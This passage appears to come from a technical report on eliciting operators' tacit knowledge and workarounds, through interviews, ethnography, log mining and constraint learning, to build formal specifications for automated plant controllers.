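2. Build a timeline. The interviewer and the operator put the events in order and mark the points at which the operator made a decision or began to see the situation differently.
3. Probe each of those points. What did the operator see, hear or smell? What did they expect to happen next? What were they trying to achieve, and what else could they have done? Did it remind them of an earlier case?
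4. Ask "what if". The interviewer changes one detail of the incident and asks whether the operator would have acted differently. It also helps to ask what a beginner would have done.

Here is an invented example. Two cooling-water pumps, A and B, draw from a tank through one shared pipe, which has a strainer to catch dirt. According to the written procedure, if the outlet pressure of pump A falls below 5 bar, the operator must start pump B and then stop pump A. One operator remembers a night when this seemed the wrong thing to do. The operator's story and the plant's log give this timeline:

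| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10 | The pressure at pump A falls below 5 bar and an alarm sounds. | Log and operator |
| 2:11 | The operator checks the current in the pump's motor and decides not to start pump B. | Operator only |
| 2:12 | The operator partly closes pump A's outlet valve. | Log and operator |
| 2:15 | The pressure is steady and above 5 bar. | Log |
| 2:40 | A field operator finds that dirt has nearly blocked the strainer. | Log and operator |

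The most important event, at 2:11, is missing from the log. When the interviewer asks what the operator noticed then, the operator says the motor current was "jumping about". The operator explains that when a pump is worn, the pressure sinks smoothly and the current stays fairly steady. A jumping current means that too little water is reaching the pump and vapour is forming inside it. Pump B would have drawn water through the same blocked pipe, and both pumps would have run short. Partly closing the valve reduced the flow to what the pipe could supply.

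The interviewer then changes the details:

| What if … | The operator's answer | What the engineer learns |
|---|---|---|
| the current had been steady? | Start pump B, as the procedure requires. | The exception depends on the current. |
| the pumps had separate pipes? | Start pump B. The next unit has separate pipes. | The exception does not apply to every unit. |
| closing the valve had not helped? | Shut the process down within five minutes. | The remedy needs a time limit. |
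| a beginner had been on duty? | They would have started pump B. Somebody once did, and both pumps failed. | There may be a record of this to check. |

For the unit with the shared pipe, the interview ends in a candidate rule:

**G** ( pressure A < 5 bar ∧ current swinging → ¬start B )

This is a missing prohibition, and the written step needs a matching exception. The engineer still has to find out how large a swing matters, because the operator could only say "more than a few amps". The explanation may also be wrong, although the blocked strainer supports it.

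The method has recovered knowledge that was missing from the written sources of other professions. In one early application, nurses in newborn intensive care units described signs of infection that medical textbooks of the time did not list. Carvalho and colleagues asked the nuclear shift supervisors in their study similar questions.

But the method depends on the operator remembering something as an incident. The counters clicked on every shift, so nobody would have chosen to tell a story about them. An interviewer might have recovered the cue by asking what the operator heard just before walking to the display, but only if the interviewer thought to ask about sounds. People also know how a story ended when they tell it, and may make their reasons neater than they were. The interviewer can use the log to correct the times and actions, but it doesn't record what the operator was thinking.

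Interviewers can also ask what operators find hard to understand. ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix* describes a project by Klein and others that included a field study of eight petrochemical panel operators. The researchers had defined a mental model as a person's understanding of how something works. After the field study, they added how the system fails, workarounds, and confusions. Eight operators are a small sample, but the four parts make a useful checklist. Confusions are easy to neglect, but an engineer who does not ask about them may formalise an operator's confusion as a fact about the plant.

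### Speaking while working and replaying a recording

In a think-aloud study, operators say what they are thinking while they work, so they have less to remember afterwards. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that this slows people down but otherwise does little to change how they think, as long as they only voice thoughts they are already having. If the researcher asks them to explain their reasons, they may start to work differently. An engineer who also wants the reasons can have the operator think aloud during the job and ask for them later.

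Thinking aloud is difficult in a control room. Operators have to talk to one another and listen for alarms, and they are likely to fall silent when they are busiest, which is when the researcher most wants to hear from them. They may also have no thoughts to report about very practised actions. The operator who responded to the clicking counters, for example, might have said only "I'll just check the reactor".

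A simulator removes some of the practical problems. Sanderson's *Understanding Cognitive Work* surveys cognitive task analysis and discusses "staged worlds", a term used by David Woods, a researcher on human-machine systems, for simulated situations designed to bring out the kind of thinking researchers want to study. In the pump example, researchers could block the strainer in one run and wear out the pump in another, then see whether operators told the two apart and what they said about it. They would know the true cause and would not have to wait for a memorable incident.

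Researchers can also record the work and play it back to the operator, stopping to ask what the operator was thinking. Henry's study of doctors and patients used a similar method. A recording supplies details the operator has forgotten and lets the interviewer ask about actions as ordinary as walking across the room. However, it can only prompt the operator with what it captured. A silent video of the simulator would have shown the operator moving to the display, but not why.

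Someone watching a replay may also explain what they see on the screen and mistake the explanation for a memory. Interviewers can help prevent this by stopping the recording before the outcome is visible and asking what the operator expected to happen next. Theureau reports in *Nuclear Reactor Control Room Simulators* that interest in such "process-tracing" methods, which follow a person's reasoning step by step, revived as researchers scaled back their ambitions to simulate operators' thinking on a computer.

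### How much experts leave out

Experts who describe their work without such help leave out a great deal. The educational psychologist Richard Clark and colleagues studied surgeons explaining how to do an operation, and estimated that the surgeons left out roughly 70 per cent of what cognitive task analysis recovers. The surgeons had good reason to be complete, since teaching the procedure is part of their job.

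The figure is hard to apply to a power station. The complete list in such comparisons usually comes from structured interviews with several experts, so it excludes anything none of them could express and understates the omissions. It may also include steps that only some experts think necessary, which would overstate them. Still, an engineer who has one operator's unaided description should assume that much of the procedure is missing, including many of the decisions.

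More people and more time do not necessarily solve the problem. DNV, a company that inspects and certifies ships, was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors use. The developers held a three-day workshop with 50 surveyors, tested new features with members of that group every two or three months, and could contact them with questions. They described this degree of contact as "ground-breaking". For *Knowns and Unknowns*, Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues interviewed developers, managers and surveyors, then accompanied seven surveyors at work for more than 80 hours.

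In the interviews, the surveyors simplified and generalised their work, so a survey sounded like a fairly orderly process. On board, they kept changing the plan to suit the ship and the circumstances, relied on "gut feeling" and made decisions as they went along. Much of a successful survey depended on dealing with the people on the ship. The developers had built a chat function, but surveyors preferred to discuss problems with colleagues by phone.

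Some developers realised that they were missing information when they talked only to surveyors. They filled the gaps with their own logic and did not always ask. In a plant, a gap filled this way would become an environment assumption that no operator had stated. A reviewer would see nothing in the specification to distinguish it from assumptions that came from operators.

This was not a fair comparison of interviews with observation, because Sporsem and colleagues interviewed only three surveyors, spent far longer on board than in interviews, and did not count what each method found. The workshop had also concentrated on the software. One developer said they discussed the current system and what the surveyors felt was missing from it. A surveyor asked about missing features has little reason to mention a gut feeling about a ship. Asking about one difficult survey, as in the critical decision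 method, might have recovered more of the unwritten work, but nobody at DNV tried this.

The study distinguishes "known unknowns" from "unknown knowns", which helps to explain the result. A known unknown is something developers know they need to find out, such as the pressure at which an operator starts a second pump, so they can ask for it directly. An unknown known is something the operator knows but the developers do not know to ask about. The swinging motor current was an unknown known until the interviewer asked what the operator had noticed.

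### Ambiguity as a cue

An interviewer can look for unknown knowns by paying attention to remarks that are hard to understand. Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi, in *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, define an ambiguity as a case in which the analyst misunderstands a customer's words or cannot make sense of them. They define tacit knowledge as anything the customer knows but does not pass on, for whatever reason.

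The evidence comes from 34 simulated interviews, all conducted by the same analyst. The customers were 11 experts in fields such as health care, agronomy and art history, and seven software engineers. Each customer brought one or more ideas for new software. The analyst and the researchers identified 232 ambiguous fragments, or about seven per interview. Some came from vague phrases such as "as possible" or words such as "all". Most depended on the context, especially on what the analyst already believed about the customer's work.

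Ferrari and colleagues describe how an analyst first has to find a meaning for the customer's words and then decides whether that meaning fits what the customer has already said. One analyst failed at the first step when an art historian said he attributed paintings to artists by the "connoisseurship method", a term the analyst did not know. The second step fails when a remark contradicts an earlier requirement. In both cases the analyst notices the problem and asks about it. Ferrari and colleagues found that pointing out an ambiguity often led the customer to disclose knowledge that had been tacit.

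A remark can also pass both steps and still be misunderstood. Suppose an operator says, "I open the valve once the level has settled." An engineer might take this to mean that the level has stopped changing, and write a formula for that. But the operator might mean only that the level has stopped rising, and would open the valve even while it was falling. Neither would notice the misunderstanding, and the engineer would leave with a precise rule that the operator does not follow.

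Trying to write the formula during the interview helps expose such ambiguities. To formalise "settled", the engineer needs a quantity, a limit and a length of time, and so has to ask how much the level may still move and how long the operator watches it. Words that caused trouble in earlier cases, such as "slowly" on the training platform and "degrade" in the nuclear emergency procedure, would have prompted the same questions. The engineer can then check the rule by asking the operator about a specific case: "If the level was falling by a centimetre a minute, would you open the valve?"

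The evidence for this is only suggestive. Ferrari and colleagues say that their interviews were not a rigorous experiment and that their counts are not a validation. The interviewer was one of the researchers and had studied ambiguity before, so he probably noticed more of it than most analysts would. The customers were describing products they wanted and had no employer to fear, as operators might. If an operator never mentions a practice, there is no ambiguous remark for the analyst to notice.

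### Language models as interviewers

A language model can interview operators at the end of every shift, while their memories are fresh, and ask them all the same follow-up questions. Before using one, an engineer would want to know how much unwritten knowledge it recovers compared with a skilled human interviewer, and how often it adds something the operator never said.

Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, built a system of this kind to study whether people would share their expertise. The participants were 61 professionals in management, sales, human resources and marketing. Each worked through a realistic problem from their own field. In one, an employee complained privately about a manager and asked that nobody file or disclose the complaint. Participants wrote down what they would do and then explained their reasoning. Two colleagues, simulated by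 the language model gpt-5.4-mini, then asked them in short conversations what to do in the situation and why.

The model then extracted separate pieces of knowledge from the answers and conversations. It classed each as factual, procedural or conditional. Conditional knowledge is the closest of the three to an if-then rule in a specification. Participants could correct or delete any item before deciding whether to share the result, and they generally changed little.

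This is weak evidence that the extracted knowledge was accurate. Participants may have agreed with it, or just wanted to finish a one-hour task that paid a fixed $10. People checking a list also notice false items more easily than missing ones. Song and colleagues designed the experiment to answer a different question, so they did not compare the model with a human interviewer or with an independent record of what the participants knew. The experiment shows that such a system can produce a list that professionals are mostly willing to accept.

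Invention would be a particular danger in a plant because a language model has learned largely from written material, including manuals and textbooks, and may fill gaps in an operator's account with what such documents usually recommend. In the pump example, it might summarise the operator's story correctly but add that the operator started pump B once the pressure had recovered, because a procedure would normally require it. The specification would then record the written procedure as the operator's own account. Engineers can guard against this by linking each extracted rule to the operator's own words and having the operator check it against a concrete case.

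To test this properly, researchers could give operators a simulated fault with known cues, assign them at random to a human or an AI interviewer, and count the cues each interviewer recovered and the false rules each added.

Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, doubts that a single conversation can recover what an expert knows, whoever conducts it. Experts often notice weak signals that something is going wrong before any formal indicator changes, but these signals rarely come up in isolated conversations. Yuan proposes AI systems that collect an expert's observations over a long period and check their interpretations with the expert. In a control room, an operator might record a vague unease about a pump, and the system could later test the operator's intuition by comparing many such notes with what happened to the pumps. The paper is a research vision, and its categories, such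 as "emerging tension", are far from measurable quantities like pressure or current.

### Reasons for withholding knowledge

Even a perfect interviewer needs operators who are willing to talk, and an operator may reasonably hesitate to help build the controller that will take over the job. The main result of the experiment by Song and colleagues was that participants were less willing to share their knowledge with AI systems than with other professionals. Of the 31 people told that other professionals would reuse their knowledge, 30 agreed to share it, compared with 23 of the 30 told that AI systems would. If the recipient made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about three times in 100.

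The participants' explanations suggest why. Five people in the AI group mentioned that they might be replaced, compared with one in the other group. One worried about a future in which "you have trained AI to replace your functions". On a seven-point scale, the AI group gave an average rating of 4.1 to the idea that sharing would reduce the influence their expertise gave them, compared with 3.1 in the other group. The AI group also expected to have less control over how others interpreted their knowledge. These two rating differences are less certain than they look, because the researchers compared 13 such ratings without correcting for multiple comparisons.

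Some of the reluctance to share was unrelated to AI. Among those who agreed to share, about 65 per cent in each group released their conversations with the simulated colleagues, while close to 90 per cent released their written answers and their reasoning. People described conversations as personal, less controlled and easy to take out of context. This could make unwritten practice harder to recover, because people may say things in conversation that they would not write down.

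Most participants in the AI group still agreed. If plant operators refused at the same rate and independently, an engineer would miss a practice known to one operator about 23 per cent of the time, and a practice known to three about 1 per cent of the time. But operators on the same crew have the same employer and the same worries, so they would probably not decide independently. If the company had just announced job cuts, all three might keep quiet.

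The experiment probably understates the problem in other ways too. The participants took part through a recruitment website, without their employers' involvement. The researchers also asked for permission to share answers only after participants had given them, so they could see when someone refused, whereas an operator in an interview can leave out a trick without anyone noticing.

Fear of discipline gives operators another reason to do this. The nuclear operators whom Carvalho and colleagues observed expected serious trouble if they departed from the procedures, and workers in the petrochemical interviews valued procedures as protection against blame. Managers may not want to hear about workarounds either. Under the American chemical safety rule, someone must certify every year that the procedures are accurate, and a documented workaround is evidence that the certification was wrong.

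American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the reports, and a pilot who reports promptly can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. But the protection does not cover deliberate violations, and most workarounds are deliberate. A plant that wanted operators to describe their workarounds would have to offer more, such as a written promise that nobody will use the interviews for discipline. It would also have to decide in advance how to handle an interview that revealed an immediate danger, because no responsible interviewer could promise to keep that secret.

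Promises about jobs may matter as much. Eight people in the AI group asked without prompting for protection against replacement or other harm to their employment, compared with one in the other group. The AI group also said they would be more willing to share if they received credit for their contributions and could correct or withdraw them. They valued credit much more than the other group did, and this is the only difference in the ratings that would clearly remain significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons.

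Other participants wanted anonymity, which is difficult to combine with a formal specification because engineers need to know where each assumption came from so that they can ask about it when the plant changes or a proof fails. One compromise is to label each interview with a code and let someone outside the plant's management keep the list of names. An engineer could then send the operator a question without learning who it was. This may not protect anonymity on a small crew, where everyone may already know which operator uses a particular trick.

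## Observation and operating data as a way to recover unwritten knowledge

Interviews recover only what operators can and will put into words. To find the rest, engineers can observe the work or search for patterns in data the plant already records. Either approach can reveal a practice that no operator thought to mention, but engineers then have to work out what it is for.

### Sociologists in an air traffic control room

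From the end of the 1980s, sociologists and computer scientists at Lancaster University studied controllers at the London Air Traffic Control Centre, hoping to design a better computer display for them. In *Control Rooms*, Martin counts this work among the first field studies intended to inform system design. The sociologists used ethnography, in which an observer spends a long time in a workplace and records in detail what people do, without starting from a list of questions.

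Sommerville, Rodden and colleagues point out in *Integrating ethnography into the requirements engineering process* that people find it hard to describe how a team divides its work, because the arrangement is informal and keeps changing.

A team of five managed each sector of airspace. Radar showed where aircraft were but not where they would be in a few minutes, so controllers relied on flight strips for that. These were slips of paper about 20 centimetres long that each listed one aircraft's route, height and expected times. A computer printed the strip up to 40 minutes before the aircraft arrived. An assistant fitted it into a holder whose colour showed the direction of flight, and a controller placed it in a rack and wrote every later instruction on it.

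Sorting paper looks like a chore that a computer should take over. But the observers found that handling the strips also helped to keep the traffic safe:

| What people did | What else it achieved | What an automated controller might need |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant fitted each strip into a holder. | The assistant read the strip and noticed errors, such as a familiar flight number bound for the wrong airport. | A check on the data for each new flight |
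| A controller placed the strip in the rack by hand. | The controller looked at related strips and saw possible problems early. | A search for conflicts each time a flight joins the list |
| Somebody propped a strip up so that it stuck out of the rack. | Colleagues could see that the flight needed attention. | The warning and the reason for it |
| Colleagues glanced at the rack. | They could see how busy the controller was and catch mistakes. | An independent check on its decisions |

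The last column applies the findings to an automated controller, which the Lancaster group was not designing.

The group's treatment of the coloured holders changed as the project went on. At first, Sommerville and colleagues made it a requirement that the system should not assign the colours, because doing this by hand forced somebody to check the data. The later prototype, which Sommerville, Bentley and colleagues, in *Cooperative Systems Design*, describe, assigned the colours automatically and ran its own checks on the data, though an assistant still handed each strip over to the controller. The first requirement preserved the action, and the prototype preserved most of its purpose. An engineer specifying a fully automatic system could write the purpose down directly:

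**G** ( flight accepted → destination plausible ∧ arrival time possible )

Controllers also departed from their manual. It told them to order the strips by the time each aircraft would pass a radio beacon, but some used a different order. Viller and Sommerville, in *Social analysis in the requirements engineering process*, mention a more surprising practice. Controllers sometimes deliberately put flights on conflicting paths to solve an immediate problem, then returned them to safe routes. An engineer might write either of these rules:

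| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| **G** ( ¬paths conflict ) | The controller can never use this manoeuvre. |
| **G** ( paths conflict → **F**≤t ¬paths conflict ) | The controller can use it if it removes the conflict within the time t. |

The second rule is closer to what controllers did, but t must be much shorter than the time the aircraft would take to come too close. The engineer would also have to consider what happens if the radio fails between the two instructions. The observation shows that controllers judged when the manoeuvre was safe, but Viller and Sommerville do not explain how, so the engineer would still have to find out.

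### From field notes to requirements

The ethnographer and the developers first spent time in the control centre and read the manuals. The developers then spent about three months building a general program for displaying flight information while the ethnographer kept observing. In regular debriefing meetings, the developers asked about anything that would be hard to automate, and the ethnographer went back to the control room to look for answers. The team then built a prototype, which the ethnographer tried first and working controllers tried later.

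The field notes were of little use without the ethnographer who wrote them. Viller and Sommerville reproduce two extracts. In the first, from an early visit, the ethnographer describes where a strip lay in the rack and how the controller wrote on it in red. The second, from later in the study, is mostly a transcript of radio talk. It leaves out other activity because the ethnographer now knew the work too well to describe it in detail. Observers, like operators, can therefore acquire unwritten knowledge without writing it down. A second observer who was new to the control room could help by asking about whatever the notes no longer explained.

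The developers and sociologists also disagreed over the word "semantics". The developers wrote a simple mathematical description of an aircraft and said it defined the aircraft's semantics. The sociologists objected that a thing's meaning depends on who is looking at it and in what context. Sommerville and colleagues treat this mainly as a misunderstanding over a technical term, but the objection matters for formal specifications. According to *Designing with Ethnography*, a strip that stuck out of the rack could mean a possible conflict, a special flight or something else that needed attention. A specification with a single symbol for "strip sticking out" would not have distinguished between these meanings.

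The sociologists were also reluctant to say which practices were critical, because they saw the work as a whole that made little sense in parts. But the developers had to decide what to build, and the sociologists eventually accepted that they could not avoid such judgements. In their own account, *From ethnographic record to system design*, Hughes, Randall and Shapiro (1992) acknowledge limits to how far an ethnographer can act as a bridge between users and designers.

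Most of the resulting requirements were constraints. One was that controllers must not be able to customise their displays in ways that stop colleagues from understanding them at a glance. Sommerville and colleagues call this a "negative" requirement. This result is encouraging because missing prohibitions are among the hardest flaws to find in a specification. But ethnography could usually show only that an action was important, not how an automated system should provide for it.

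The ethnographer had found some fairly minor problems with the prototype, but when the controllers tried it, they found major defects that the ethnographer had missed. Sommerville and colleagues think this was because an observer who is not a trained controller cannot pick up the technical details just by watching. Observation therefore did not remove the need to consult the controllers.

The controllers reacted well to the prototype, but the trial did not include a radar simulator, and the researchers did not compare their method with others. They "suspect" a conventional analysis would have missed the patterns they found, which is plausible but untested.

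### Making observation faster

According to Martin, the Lancaster project did not lead directly to a new air traffic control system. NATS's *Managing the transition from paper to digital* (2018) records that NATS, Britain's air traffic service, started to move its London Terminal Control centre from paper to electronic strips only in November 2017, after nearly three years of joint work with its Canadian counterpart. NATS's *Pencils down, please!* (2018) gives the Canadian side. Controllers can evidently work without paper, but this does not show which functions of the paper strips the electronic ones preserved.

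For *Is Paper Safer?*, Mackay spent four months studying a team of air traffic controllers in Paris and compared eight control rooms in France and the Netherlands. She reports that many attempts at automation failed because controllers remained attached to paper strips, and concludes that too little was known to simply get rid of them.

Ethnography can take months, or even years when sociologists do it for their own research. Viller and Sommerville describe a shorter version, "quick and dirty" ethnography, in which several brief visits alternate with debriefing meetings. The justification is that the benefit to designers starts to diminish quite early. This may be true of everyday practices, which an observer sees on every visit, but it is less likely for a workaround that operators need twice a year.

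The Lancaster group later developed Coherence, a method that gives software engineers a list of questions so that they can study a workplace without training in sociology. For example, the engineer asks whether procedures always work, how they fail, and when people bypass them. *Ethnographically informed analysis for software engineers* (Viller and Sommerville, 2000) demonstrates the method on the original fieldwork from London. This shows that the questions can organise what ethnographers have already found, but it does not show that an engineer using them would have made the same findings.

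### Mining rules from records

Specification mining starts from recordings instead of observers. A program searches the records of how a system has behaved and infers logical rules that fit them. For a plant, the rules often use signal temporal logic, which extends temporal logic with conditions on measured values, such as "level ≤ 2.5 m". The simplest method has three steps:

1. Choose a template with a blank in it, such as **G** ( level ≤ c ), which means that the level never exceeds c.
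2. Fit the blank to some of the records, by finding the smallest c that none of them exceeds.
3. Test the completed rule on records that the program has not used.

In an invented example, the written procedure for a tank tells operators to start a pump when the level reaches 2.8 metres. An engineer has records from nine shifts and tries a second template, in which the pump is running within t minutes whenever the level is above 2 metres. Once started, the pump always runs until the level is back below 2 metres.

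| Shift | Used for | Highest level | Time from 2 m to pump start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fitting | 2.3 m | 4 min |
| 2 | Fitting | 2.1 m | 2 min |
| 3 | Fitting | 2.5 m | 6 min |
| 4 | Fitting | 2.4 m | 5 min |
| 5 | Fitting | 2.2 m | 3 min |
| 6 | Fitting | 2.4 m | 5 min |
| 7 | Testing | 2.3 m | 4 min |
| 8 | Testing | 2.7 m | 9 min |
| 9 | Testing | 2.4 m | 5 min |

The first six shifts give these rules:

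**G** ( level ≤ 2.5 m )

**G** ( level > 2 m → **F**≤6 min pump on )

Neither rule is in the written procedure. The program detected, without an interview, that operators start the pump well before they have to. Shifts 7 and 9 fit both rules, and shift 8 breaks both. The pump started late on shift 8, which probably explains the high level. If so, the first rule holds only while operators follow the second, and it would be a false environment assumption for a controller that waited until the level reached 2.8 metres to start the pump.

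The engineer could raise the limits to 2.7 metres and nine minutes to fit all nine shifts, but would then have no fresh records to test them on. Asking the operator what happened on shift 8 would be more useful, and would also be a good way to start a critical decision interview.

One failure in three tests is unsurprising. If the shifts are alike and independent, the highest level of all nine is equally likely to fall on any of them, so the chance that at least one test shift breaks the first rule is three in nine. More generally, after n shifts, the chance that the next one exceeds the previous maximum is 1/(n + 1). To reduce that to one in 10,000, the engineer would need 9,999 shifts, or about nine years of records at three shifts a day, and few plants stay the same for that long.

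Choosing the smallest value of c that fits also needs a justification. Any higher limit fits the nine shifts too, so these records cannot show where danger begins. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) describes mining from two sets of records, one of acceptable behaviour and one of unacceptable behaviour. If a tenth shift had reached 3.1 metres and an engineer had marked it as unacceptable, the limit would have to be between 2.7 and 3.1 metres. But plants have few records of unacceptable behaviour, because operators work to prevent it.

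A wider search produces more false rules, because a program that tries thousands of combinations of templates and signals will find some that pass by coincidence. If 1,000 of the candidates are meaningless and each has a 5 per cent chance of passing the test, about 50 will pass. Somebody who knows the plant then has to separate the real practices from the coincidences.

Recent research has widened the range of rules that programs can learn. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* covers rules with time limits, which matter in industrial automation because a correct action can come too late. It converts the problem into an easier one without timing. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) goes beyond true-or-false events by first discovering functions that describe how data values change, then building temporal rules from them.

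*Formal Specifications with Data-Driven Signal Analysis* (2026) combines a formula written by an engineer with machine learning. The formula selects a stretch of the record, such as the period after a disturbance when a signal should settle. A program then measures features of that stretch and learns to distinguish correct records from suspicious ones. The engineer does not have to define "settled" exactly, which operators often find hard to do. But a learned classification may be harder for an operator to check than a stated limit.

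An engineer cannot predict from this evidence how many of the operators' practices a program would recover at a particular plant, or how many false rules it would add. In the Atlantic air traffic project, the rule-revising program added at least one condition that was not in the real rule.

### Inferring prohibitions from what experts avoid

Inverse constraint learning can sometimes distinguish actions that operators must not take from actions they have never needed. It does this by finding occasions when an action would have helped but an expert operator did not take it.

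*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the task as recovering the constraint that an expert obeys while pursuing a known goal. In another invented example, an operator has to empty a vessel as quickly as possible. There are three routes:

| Route | Time | Valve 7 | Pump 2 | Used by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 min | Open | Running | Never |
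| B | 30 min | Closed | Running | Always |
| C | 45 min | Closed | Off | Never |

The program starts with no prohibitions and looks for the fastest route, which is A. It then compares its choice with the expert's and looks for the prohibition c that best separates them. In simplified form, each candidate gets the score

J(program, c) − J(expert, c)

where J is how often a plan does what c would forbid. Route A opens valve 7 and route B does not, so a ban on opening valve 7 scores 1 − 0 = 1. Both routes use pump 2, so a ban on running the pump scores 1 − 1 = 0. The program adopts the ban on valve 7 and searches again. The fastest remaining route is B, which matches the expert, and the search ends.

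The expert's choices don't show whether route C is dangerous, because C is slower than B and the expert would avoid it either way. The method can find only those prohibitions that stop the expert from doing something they would otherwise do.

The program also cannot distinguish a rule that valve 7 must always stay closed from a rule that it must stay closed only while pump 2 is running, because both score 1. If the operator opens valve 7 during another job, when pump 2 is off, the first rule must be wrong. Demonstrations of several tasks therefore help, and the 2025 method uses a multi-task approach.

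Each time an operator chooses another route over route A, the evidence that A is forbidden grows. Suppose an operator who was free to use A would choose it 70 per cent of the time. Choosing another route is then about 3.3 times as likely if A is forbidden as if it is allowed. Five such choices in a row, made independently, would be about 400 times as likely if A is forbidden.

That calculation assumes that time is all the operator cares about. If valve 7 is merely stiff and operators dislike turning it, they would avoid it just as consistently, and no number of records of this task could show whether they were following a safety rule or avoiding hard work. A controller that could move the valve with a motor, but had learned the avoidance as a safety rule, would take slower routes for no reason.

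*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Earlier methods assumed all demonstrations came from one type of expert whose goals were already known. The new method sorts the demonstrations into groups, learns a separate set of priorities for each, and looks for constraints shared by all groups. If one crew avoids valve 7 and another uses it, the avoidance is probably a preference. But a preference common to every crew would still look like a constraint.

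The methods also need demonstrations that are close to the best available. If a tired operator takes the slow route by mistake, the method could infer a prohibition that does not exist. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) states that existing approaches may need many demonstrations to learn a constraint accurately. It belongs to a line of work on choosing informative demonstrations instead of collecting whatever is available. A plant could do something similar in a simulator by asking operators to empty the vessel with pump 2 switched off and watching whether they open valve 7.

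Much of this research concerns robots. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), for example, cites earlier studies of manipulation and path planning. A robot can repeat a movement many times with a clearly defined goal, such as the shortest path, but control room operators balance production, equipment wear, their colleagues' workload and the risk of blame. An engineer would have to describe these goals fairly well before drawing conclusions from what operators avoid.

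### Operating logs and alarm histories

Many plants already store the data these methods use in a database called a historian, which keeps measurements, alarms and operators' inputs. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) reports that plants log operators' manual interventions but rarely analyse them. In an earlier analysis, a gas company's way of recording its data made it hard to extract meaningful measures of behaviour.

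Amazu and colleagues asked 92 people, most of them master's students in chemical engineering, to handle three faults on a simulator of a formaldehyde plant. The researchers calculated from the simulator's logs how long each participant took to switch a valve to manual control, how many procedures and plant displays they opened, and how they dealt with alarms. Some of these measures helped predict whether a participant would respond successfully.

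It was harder to tell from the logs what participants knew. Amazu and colleagues suggest that opening more displays than necessary may indicate good awareness of the plant, but somebody who was lost might do the same. They also measured accuracy by how close a participant's setting came to the middle of the range in the written procedure, so an operator with a good reason to choose a different value would have scored badly. If a plant judged its own records this way, it would classify useful unwritten practices as mistakes.

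Engineers can use alarm histories to find practices that nobody would think of as an incident. If operators on every shift acknowledge an alarm within two seconds and do nothing else, they probably regard it as meaningless. If an alarm limit changes from 2 to 3 metres every Tuesday and changes back an hour later, somebody may be using it as a reminder, like the Canadian operators who adjusted set points. In both cases the engineer can show the operators the relevant line of the printout and ask about it.

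Shift logs are less regular but may give reasons. An entry such as "started pump early, tanker due at six" explains an action that the historian records only as a change from "off" to "on". A language model could search years of entries for phrases such as "as usual" or "had to" and match them with measurements from the same hour. But operators are likely to leave out whatever seems obvious, because they write the logs for colleagues who know the plant, and whatever might cause trouble, because managers can read them.

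### Registers of workarounds

Some workarounds should already be on a list, because *Operator Workarounds* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy standard, advises plants to identify and assess equipment faults that force operators to compensate. It warns that faults that are manageable individually can together become a serious burden, and that long-standing faults make it more likely that someone will operate the equipment incorrectly.

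An entry in such a register can correct a specification. Suppose a level transmitter reads 10 centimetres too low in cold weather, and operators add the difference in their heads. The entry shows that the environment assumption **G** (reading = level) is false and supplies the missing correction. When technicians replace the transmitter, the correction becomes an error. Engineers would therefore need to link each correction to the fault that made it necessary and remove it once the fault is gone.

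The combined burden also changes when a controller takes over. Correcting 20 faulty readings at once can distract an operator but not a computer. However, the computer can't free a sticking valve by hand, so a workaround that takes an operator five minutes may be impossible for the controller.

A register organised around faulty equipment will miss workarounds that have other causes. For example, the nuclear crew that left a pump connected during a leak test had working equipment but three conflicting documents. The register will also miss a fault that operators have worked around for so long that they no longer consider it a fault.

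### Events and cues that never reach the records

The London controllers coordinated much of their work by pointing at strips, glancing at each other's racks and noticing where a colleague was looking. A power station's data historian would not have recorded any of this, or the rumour about a scaffold that led a nuclear operator to start the backup boiler, boiler 2. The log would show only that somebody tried to start boiler 2 while boiler 1 was officially available, and a program trained on it might learn a preference for boiler 2.

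Cameras and microphones could capture more, and AI systems could search the recordings. But constant recording might lead operators to move doubtful practices from the control room to places without cameras.

Operating records contain almost no emergencies. If a fault occurs on average once in 20 years, five years of data have about a 22 per cent chance of containing it. Pooling five years of data from ten similar plants would raise the chance to about 92 per cent, but would yield only two or three examples on average, possibly from plants with different equipment and operating habits. Simulator runs are a better source for rare faults, although they include only faults that somebody has thought of.

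Ordinary operating records are plentiful, but a dangerous habit looks the same in them as a safe rule. Constraint learning applied to the Texas City start-ups might even have produced a rule forbidding the level that the written procedure required, because experienced operators made some effort to avoid it. Data from more start-ups by the same crews would only have strengthened that result.

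## Turning recovered practice into a checked specification

Suppose an engineer has learned that crews use the spray to free a blocked cooling circuit, as the nuclear crew did at the end of its overnight shutdown. The engineer still has to decide what an AI controller should do when the same circuit stops. There are five options:

| Decision | When it makes sense | For the spray |
|---|---|---|
| Permit it | The practice is safe in every state the controller could meet. | The controller may spray at any time. |
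| Permit it under conditions | It is safe in some states, and instruments can identify them. | The controller may spray if certain readings are within limits. |
| Forbid it | It could do serious harm, or nobody can establish why it is safe. | The controller never sprays, and the circuit stays blocked. |
| Change the plant or procedure | It makes up for a fault that engineers can remove. | The procedure lowers the pressure before the pumps stop. |
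| Hand over to a person | The decision depends on something no instrument measures. | The controller calls the supervisor. |

Few practices can be permitted unconditionally, because operators usually apply conditions they haven't mentioned. A ban is easy to verify but doesn't solve the problem that led to the practice. Handing over to a person works only if that person has enough time and recent practice. A change to the plant or procedure is worth considering early, because it may remove the need for the workaround and for any rule about it.

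### What the spray depends on

To find the conditions, the engineer would start with how the spray works. The NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual, Section 10.2, Pressurizer Pressure Control System* describes a common American design. The pressuriser holds water and steam. Valves spray cooler water from the primary circuit into the steam, some of the steam condenses, and the pressure falls. The plant that Carvalho and colleagues studied may differ in detail, so its own engineers would have to check each point below.

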